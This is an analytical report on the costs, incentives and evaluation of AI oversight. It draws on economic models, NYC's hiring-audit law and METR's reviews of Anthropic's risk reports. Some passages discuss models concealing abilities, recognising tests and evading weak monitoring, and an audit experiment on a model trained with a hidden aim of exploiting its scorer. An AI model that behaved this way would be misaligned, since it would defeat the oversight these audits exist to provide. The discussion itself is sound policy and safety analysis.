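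The study of web suppliers applies to AI more easily, because the market concentration it found came from customers' choices. Websites that feared fines dropped lesser-known suppliers and kept Google. Similarly, a hospital worried about liability may buy its AI from a developer with many audit reports, even if a start-up sells a safer product and is legally exempt from audits. An exemption doesn't help a small developer whose customers want an audit anyway, but cheap voluntary audits might.

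### French firms with 49 employees

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied companies in France, where many labour rules begin when a company reaches 50 employees. If these rules discourage growth, companies just below the threshold should have less reason to invent things, because a successful invention would push them over it.

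The three economists used administrative records on French companies and found that the share of firms with new patents falls sharply just below 50 employees. When demand rose in a company's export markets for reasons outside its control, the company usually patented more, but companies just below the threshold increased their patenting much less. The economists fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.4 per cent. Nearly all the loss was in incremental improvements, because companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt an innovation big enough to make crossing it worthwhile.

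This is strong evidence that thresholds can discourage innovation, because the changes in demand abroad had nothing to do with French labour law. The 5.4 per cent figure is less certain than the drop below the threshold because it depends on the model. For an AI developer with $500 million of revenue and a 20 per cent margin, the $5 million bill in the earlier example is 5 per cent of profit, which is at least as heavy a burden as the French rules.

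A frontier developer would still be unlikely to stay small to avoid regulation. A French manufacturer might remain near 50 employees for a decade, but an AI company that has raised billions from investors has to pass $500 million quickly or fail. It may take only a few weeks to grow through the range where limiting its growth would be profitable. Developers are more likely to stay just below the compute threshold, since they can choose the size of a training run quite precisely. If several companies announced models trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, regulators would have good reason to suspect that the law had influenced the design.

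### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Besides imposing costs, a safety requirement could reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could happen when the requirement applies to companies that adapt a model for a particular use, such as a chatbot for a bank, but the developer of the underlying model has no duty of its own.

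The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the app company, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The app company improves it, and the product goes on sale.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Each company pays the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. If *d* is the safety of the developer's model, *s* is the safety of the finished product and the companies share revenue equally, their profits are

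developer: s/2 − d²

app company: s/2 − (s − d)²

Without a rule, each company improves the product's safety until further improvement would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. Each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Suppose the regulator then requires the app company to reach 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that the app company must deliver 0.49 however safe the product is when it receives it, so the developer spends nothing on safety. The app company does all the work and barely breaks even.

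| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | App company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| App company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| App company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| App company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and app company 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

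If the two companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save, so it carries on as before. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, but the app company makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that every division of revenue in which both companies get a share has some harmful range, and that the range is wider when the developer gets more. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the app company backfired there too.

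In the last row of the table, suitable minimums on both companies double safety and raise each company's profit by a third. Both companies would have liked this outcome without a law, but neither could trust the other to do its part, because each pays the full cost of its own improvements and collects only half of the extra revenue. The law holds both to the minimums, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

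The higher profits depend on customers paying for safety. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives a bank's customers wrong answers, but poor for biological weapons, because most buyers will pay nothing extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. The game also has only one developer, whereas a real bank could switch to another if it could tell that its supplier had stopped doing safety work.

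### Why a later model disagrees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. This model also has one developer, but several companies use its AI. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then each company negotiates a fee, adds its own safety training and competes with the others for customers. Accidents cost the companies money, and that cost falls as total safety training rises, at a rate taken from research on how AI models improve with more data.

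The two papers differ in how an app company responds when the developer does less. In the game above, the app company adds the same 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a worse model means a worse product until the legal minimum applies. In Tsoy's model, each company aims for a fixed total:

company's safety training = target − developer's contribution

Each company adds enough safety to reach its target, or nothing if the developer has already done enough. Suppose the target is 100 units. If the developer contributes 40, each company adds 60. If the developer cuts its contribution to 20, each company adds 80, and the products are as safe as before. A legal minimum of 90 changes nothing because everyone already exceeds it, but a minimum of 120 raises safety to 120.

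Which model is closer to reality depends on whether app companies can make up for a developer's neglect. A travel agency, Tsoy's example, can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice about cancelled bookings. But the agency probably can't find or remove a hidden tendency to deceive users, because it lacks the staff and access to the model's weights. The optimistic result is therefore more believable for everyday mistakes, and Tsoy limits it to those, excluding catastrophic risk.

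In the newer economic model, strict rules reduce profits, and companies may respond by not using AI, or the developer may leave the market. Moderate rules on the developer can raise the industry's total profit, because safer training benefits every company that uses the developer's AI model and the developer can't collect the whole benefit in fees. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and the main measure of welfare counts profits and consumers' purchases but not the harm that accidents do to consumers. If it counted that harm, stricter rules would look better.

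Neither model supports regulating only the uses of AI with a lenient standard, which at best has no effect and at worst lets the developer stop trying. This weakens the case for leaving AI entirely to the agencies that oversee banks, hospitals and aircraft. Those agencies could avoid the problem by setting standards above what companies already achieve, though the app companies would then bear most of the cost. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the developer, and the EU's act covers developers as well as high-risk uses, so these laws are less likely to backfire in this way.

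### The cost of waiting

Rules that delay a model's release can also delay its benefits, a loss that compliance budgets leave out. Suppose a new model would help researchers find treatments that prevent 1 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. If a review delayed all those treatments by three months, about 150,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The actual delay to patients might be much shorter, because medicines spend years in clinical trials and a shortage of trial sites could hold them up anyway. The delay also depends on the type of rule, since an agency with a long queue could hold up a release for a long time, while disclosure on the day of release, as in California, causes almost no delay.

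The FDA's fees show that money can speed up reviews. The 1992 law tied the fees to targets for faster reviews. In a 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of getting drugs to patients sooner under that law and its first renewal, and converted it into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn at 56,000 years. The conversion is rough, and the harm estimate covers only withdrawn drugs. Even so, understaffing a regulator looks like a false economy. For a model that brings the public $1 billion of benefits a month, spending another $10 million on testers would pay for itself by shortening a single review by a little over seven hours.

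Blocking a model that people already use also disrupts their work, though perhaps less than it seems. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In a first study of about 8,000 people, Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, as many users found ways round the ban. In a later version with more than 36,000 people, experienced programmers got less routine work done, while less experienced ones briefly did more and better work. AI was much less capable then, so a similar ban would probably be more disruptive now.

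The economist Charles Jones has tried to put the possible harm on the same scale as these costs. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the value that American policymakers typically place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Someone who faces a 1 per cent risk of dying should then be willing to pay

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to remove it, which is more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year per person, or over 5 per cent of the economy. Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent.

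Spending on safety is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, so Jones builds a model in which it does so with varying success. In most of the cases he considers, the best amount to spend is at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or more than 10,000 times the $28 million requested for CAISI. The figure would be far lower if the risk were tiny or if nobody knew how to reduce it, and both points are disputed. But even if Jones's estimate were a thousand times too high, the request would still be too small.

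His argument supports spending on safety much more clearly than it supports delay. Research and testing take money, while a delay also forgoes the benefits the model would have produced in the meantime. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. If AI only makes people richer, those who already live comfortably should accept very little, because extra income adds less and less to their lives. If AI also cures diseases, they should accept considerably more, since they would be risking years of life to gain years of life. A pause that prevents a small chance of extinction can still be worth 150,000 lives, but only if safety researchers use the time to reduce the danger. Otherwise, the pause postpones the risk along with the benefits.

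### Whether clear rules speed things up

Supporters of regulation often reply that good rules help innovation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, whereas unclear liability paralyses companies. For example, suppose a bank could earn $4 million from an AI system, but without settled rules it sees a 50 per cent chance that a court or regulator will later make it withdraw the system, at a loss of $10 million. On average it would lose $3 million, so it waits. If a clear rule removed that risk and cost $2 million to follow, the bank would make a profit of $2 million and go ahead.

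This works only if the rule is clear. A law that requires companies to keep catastrophic risk at "acceptable levels" may replace one uncertainty with another. A clear statement that no rule applied would also help the bank, so the argument supports certainty more than it supports regulation. But where customers hold back because they fear the product itself, a rule that makes it safer could reassure them in a way that such a statement can't.

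Abiri's evidence comes mostly from environmental regulation. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on companies' competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. The review is good evidence against predictions that regulation will ruin companies. He goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Tesla did profit from them, because American rules let it sell credits to carmakers whose vehicles polluted more. In 2020 it earned about $1.6 billion from credits, more than twice its net profit of $721 million. But the American frontier laws offer no similar incentive, because companies are not paid under them for making safer models. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is also hard to reconcile with the fall in European start-up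 investment after the GDPR.

Abiri also doubts that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that fast, a country gains little by giving up safety rules for a few months' advantage. But if a country is only a few months ahead, one long review could erase its lead. A government may need the better model during those months to defend its networks against AI-assisted attacks, whereas a company selling chatbots can recover from being behind for a quarter.

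## How to judge whether oversight works

Whether oversight is worth its cost depends on how much danger it removes, and nobody can learn that from an agency's annual report. Anyone judging an oversight institution has to find out whether it exists in the form its designers intended, whether developers behave differently because of it, and whether less harm happens.

By 2029 a researcher could check compliance with the Illinois audit law by counting the large developers that had hired an auditor and published a summary. To find out whether the law changed developers' behavior, the researcher would need to know how often they skipped their own tests before and after it. Finding out whether it prevented disasters would require estimating how many would have happened without it. Governments tend to report compliance, because documents are easy to count. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the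 frameworks it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. An official can confirm the first two by visiting a website, and may not check the others.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Gujarat's factories hired auditors and filed reports as the law required, but the auditors systematically understated the pollution. Researchers could also measure conduct and harm because factory chimneys emit something every working day, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare to study this way.

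### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose that without oversight the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and that a scheme that works would halve it. An observer starts out undecided and gives the scheme a 50 per cent chance of working. Then a year passes without a catastrophe. The chance of such a year was 99.5 per cent if the scheme works and 99 per cent if it doesn't, so the observer's confidence should rise to

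0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.99) = 50.1 per cent

Twenty years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the scheme works only to about 52.5 per cent. A catastrophe in the first year would lower that probability to 33 per cent, which is the chance that the scheme worked and the public was unlucky. A catastrophe is therefore much more informative than a quiet year, but it would not prove that the scheme had failed.

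A quiet year can also have causes other than oversight. The models may be too weak to do much damage, or nobody with bad intentions may have tried. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. As far as anyone knows, no attack followed, so someone who judged the filters by the absence of attacks would have concluded that they were working the whole time.

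Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but the counts are hard to interpret unless developers also publish how much their models did and how much of that they searched. If a developer finds 20 cases of unauthorised access in 1 million agent tasks one year and 30 cases in 3 million tasks the next, the number has risen by half but the rate has halved. The rate might also fall because the developer searched less thoroughly.

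### Seven criteria

Since harm is so hard to observe, most judgements have to rest on features that would make an institution likely to reduce it. An outsider could check each of these:

- Independence: how much of the overseer's income comes from one developer, and has it published findings that the developer disliked?
- Expertise: what share of known faults does it find?
- Access: which requests for documents, staff or models did the developer refuse?
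- Speed: how many days pass between a discovery and a change to the model, and is that less than the time between releases?
- Power to act: what happens if the developer says no?
- Accountability: who can reverse a bad decision, and does the overseer publish its mistakes?
- Cost: what do taxpayers, developers and customers pay, including the value of delayed products?

The table applies these criteria to the five main designs as they stand in December 2026. The entries are judgements, and amending one clause of a law could change several of them.

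| | Disclosure | Licensed evaluators | Insurance | Blocking agency | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: developers report on themselves | Moderate: developers choose and usually pay | Moderate: insurers lose money on bad risks but want clients | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians | Weak if rivals check each other, better with outside inspectors |
| Expertise | Strong: developers know their models best | Moderate, with few trained people | Weak so far | Weak at present budgets | Weak: no agreed measure of capability |
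| Access | The public sees summaries | Supervised reading in Illinois, nearly everything under the FRONTIER Act | Whatever the policy requires | Whatever the law allows, which is a lot in the EU | Poor across borders |
| Speed | Days to weeks | A report every six to twelve months | Yearly renewal, and claims can take years | Days in an emergency, months in court | Probably years to negotiate |
| Power to act | Fines for missing or false reports | Advice only | Higher premiums or refusal of cover | Can stop or recall a model | Little without a law or treaty |
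| Accountability | Readers can criticise but seldom verify | Government can withdraw a licence | Insurers pay for their mistakes, up to what they own | Courts and legislators can intervene | Unsettled |
| Cost | Low | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year per developer | Perhaps hundreds of millions a year per developer | Tens of millions a year, plus delays | Cheap to run, but postpones benefits |

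To prevent harm, an overseer has to see a fault, recognise it, report it honestly and get it fixed. Because all four steps must succeed, it would be a mistake to score each entry and add up the scores. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed about 66 per cent of the time. If the developer fixes only 10 per cent of the reported faults, that falls to 7 per cent, and even perfect evaluators could raise it only to 10 per cent. Improving the weakest step therefore helps far more than improving the others. For licensed evaluators, the weakest step is getting faults fixed, because they have little power to act, so an agency that could act on their findings would help more than better-qualified evaluators would.

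The order in which governments build the parts matters too. In a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan describes OpenAI's blueprint as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. Its safety tests, comparable reports and outside audits all depend on methods that nobody has developed yet, so the blueprint could look strong in a table like this and still be unable to start. Khan also suggests that government staff might work faster and more independently than a new private industry, since there are only about five developers to examine.

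### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers employers that use software to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must commission an audit every year, post a summary on their website, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

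The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

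In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Only 18 of the 391 employers posted an audit, but that doesn't show that the rest broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does. If 5 per cent of the employers used such tools, about 20 had to post an audit and about 90 per cent of them complied. If half used such tools, about 196 had to post one and only 9 per cent complied. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them, since a published ratio of 0.6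 could help a rejected applicant sue.

New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. At that rate, with a minimum fine of $500, a non-compliant company under review could expect to pay about $30 for a first violation, though fines can build up if the violation continues.

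The department relied mostly on complaints, and received two in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right office. Many applicants had no reason to call. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), they often didn't know an AI tool was screening them, and the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

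So the city built the institution, but poorly. Nobody knows how much employers changed their conduct, because nobody knows which ones were required to. Neither inquiry measured whether discrimination fell.

Companies have less room to exempt themselves from frontier laws, because compute and revenue are easier to establish than how much a manager relies on a piece of software. But developers still decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If a developer filed no incident reports for a year, Californian officials would have the same trouble interpreting that. Requiring such a company to file a signed statement that it had nothing to report, with its reasons, would improve the system at little expense. Officials could then check the statement and punish the company if it was false.

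### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably don't have strong abilities they can conceal, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser faults. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

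METR published an outside opinion on this argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples missing from the public one. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and ran no new tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

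Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

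The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself, because good safeguards might also work on somewhat stronger models, whereas if the models were safe because they were weak, each improvement removes some of the protection. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The October review came out 97 days after the report's cut-off date. At double speed, that is more than six months of progress at the old rate, so readers should be wary of applying the review's conclusion to newer models.

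In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, partly because of the models' limited abilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

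An evaluator that always agrees with the developer may be right every time, or it may be too close to the developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The point about authority is hard to answer. The charge of dependence is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public and takes no payment from it. Friendship could still soften METR's judgement without outsiders noticing.

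METR learned more when it had more access. Between 12 August and 29 October, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". People who read only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

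Readers outside the company didn't gain as much. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact confidential information, and in November it heavily redacted the evidence behind METR's estimate of research speed. METR could at least say which important evidence it had been unable to discuss. A regulator with access to the unredacted version could check whether the redactions were justified, but nobody does this yet.

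### How much risk oversight has to remove

Even a good evaluator might cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose that oversight of frontier developers costs $200 million a year, including the developers' own work. It breaks even when

reduction in yearly probability × size of the loss = $200 million

| Size of the loss | Necessary reduction in its yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points |
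| $10 billion | 2 points |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points |

Oversight at this price is very unlikely to pay for itself through preventing $1 billion losses alone. If such a loss has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, preventing it completely is worth only $50 million a year. For a $1 trillion loss, cutting the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000) is worth $200 million a year, which is enough to cover the price. A decent institution might manage that if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, since it would need to remove only a fifth of it. But if the risk is 0.01 per cent, even eliminating it would achieve only half the reduction needed. People who agree about how well an institution works can therefore disagree about whether to fund it, because they estimate the danger differently.

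One scheme can also reduce several risks. Suppose a $200 million scheme cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by 2 percentage points, of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 points, and of a $1 trillion loss by 0.01 points. The expected benefits are $20 million, $100 million and $100 million. Together they exceed the cost by $20 million, though none would justify the scheme alone.

This calculation omits some costs and benefits. If reviews also delay $300 million of benefits each year, the true cost is $500 million, and the reduction in risk needed to justify it, for a $1 trillion loss, rises to 0.05 percentage points. An agency might also abuse its powers or drive development to a less careful country, and neither harm appears in its budget. But a society may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. The calculation also needs a dollar value for deaths.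 At the $10 million per life that American policymakers typically use, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, but there is no sensible figure for the end of humanity. Oversight can also be useful before it prevents any harm, if it shows officials which dangers are real.

Official appraisals normally treat auditors' wages as a cost. If they counted wages as a benefit, a scheme that spent its entire budget on wages would pass the test without preventing anything. Suppose $120 million of the $200 million budget goes on wages, and a minister subtracts that as a gain for workers. The cost then appears to be $80 million. To justify it, the scheme would need to reduce the risk of a $1 trillion loss by only 0.008 percentage points instead of 0.02, although the auditors would be no better at preventing disasters.

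### Testing the evaluators

The break-even test requires a figure for how much oversight reduces risk, and nobody has one. But officials don't have to wait for a disaster to measure how well evaluators find faults.

The most direct method is to plant faults and count how many the evaluator finds. In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a hijacking had not revealed this weakness. For a compliance audit, officials could arrange with a developer to put a few false dates in its records or remove a few approvals. For a test of the model, somebody has to train a faulty one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored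 its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The experiment was small, but it supports giving evaluators more than black-box access.

Testing an evaluator on a small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of how well it performs. If it finds 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The test should also include sound models, because an evaluator that flagged everything would find every fault. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of fault that people have thought to plant.

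A second evaluator can help to estimate how many natural faults the first one missed. Suppose that the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which gives an estimated total of

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two evaluators have found 16, so about four remain to be found. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes the evaluators search independently. If both use the same tests, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. The Comptroller's repeat review of New York's 32 companies shows how much even a simple second check can reveal.

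When Anthropic widened its search for intrusions this summer, it again found all four known incidents, including the one it had first missed. This is some evidence that the new method works. But all four came from exercises the same partner built, with the same kind of mistaken internet connection, so finding them is only weak evidence that the search would catch a different type of incident.

To learn whether oversight changes developers' conduct, a government could introduce it in stages. Officials might choose three of six developers by lot to begin audits in January, start the other three a year later, and compare how often each group skips required tests during that year. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if audits made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three audited first were also the three that skipped the fewest tests. Even a trial this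 small could therefore produce some evidence. California's law takes effect in 2026 and New York's in 2027, but this unplanned staggering makes a poor experiment because largely the same companies operate in both states. Staging works better with hundreds of companies that adapt models for banks or hospitals. Delaying audits would be hard to defend if officials thought the developers still waiting might cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

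Evaluators could also publish forecasts and let others score them. If an evaluator says that each of 50 safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of failing within three months, about five should fail. If 15 do, the evaluator is too optimistic, and readers can adjust for it. The licensing authority would need to collect these records for every evaluator, including faults discovered only after a favourable report, because evaluators would otherwise advertise only their successes.

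A pilot lets officials find practical problems before a rule becomes binding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It showed that four competitors would let the same evaluator look at their internal use of AI. But all four had agreed to take part, and a reluctant developer might hand over less information. Officials who run a pilot should also write down beforehand what result would make them abandon the scheme, because organisers can find something to call a success in almost any pilot.

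### Company safety scorecards

Several groups grade AI companies on safety. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on dozens of indicators. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. The grades are cheap to produce and easy to understand, and they make it embarrassing for a company to publish nothing.

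The grades are weak evidence of safety. The graders work mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer can raise its grade by describing its existing practices more fully. They also see only what the company knows and is willing to disclose. When Anthropic received the top grade in July 2025, its biological-weapons filters had been off for its contractors for about two months, and the panel could not have learned this from the published material.

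The ranking can also depend on the weights. Suppose company A scores 90 for openness and 50 for testing, while company B scores 60 and 70. If both subjects count equally, A wins by 70 to 65. If testing counts for 70 per cent, B wins by 67 to 62. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so a scorecard should show the separate marks and how the order changes with the weights.

A scorecard would deserve more trust if researchers found that companies with higher grades later had fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use. They couldn't rely on the companies' own reports, because the most open developers would probably report the most incidents and seem the most dangerous. Independent evaluators would have to search every company's records in the same way. For now, a low grade is a good reason to ask a developer for missing documents, but it's still worth auditing developers with high grades.
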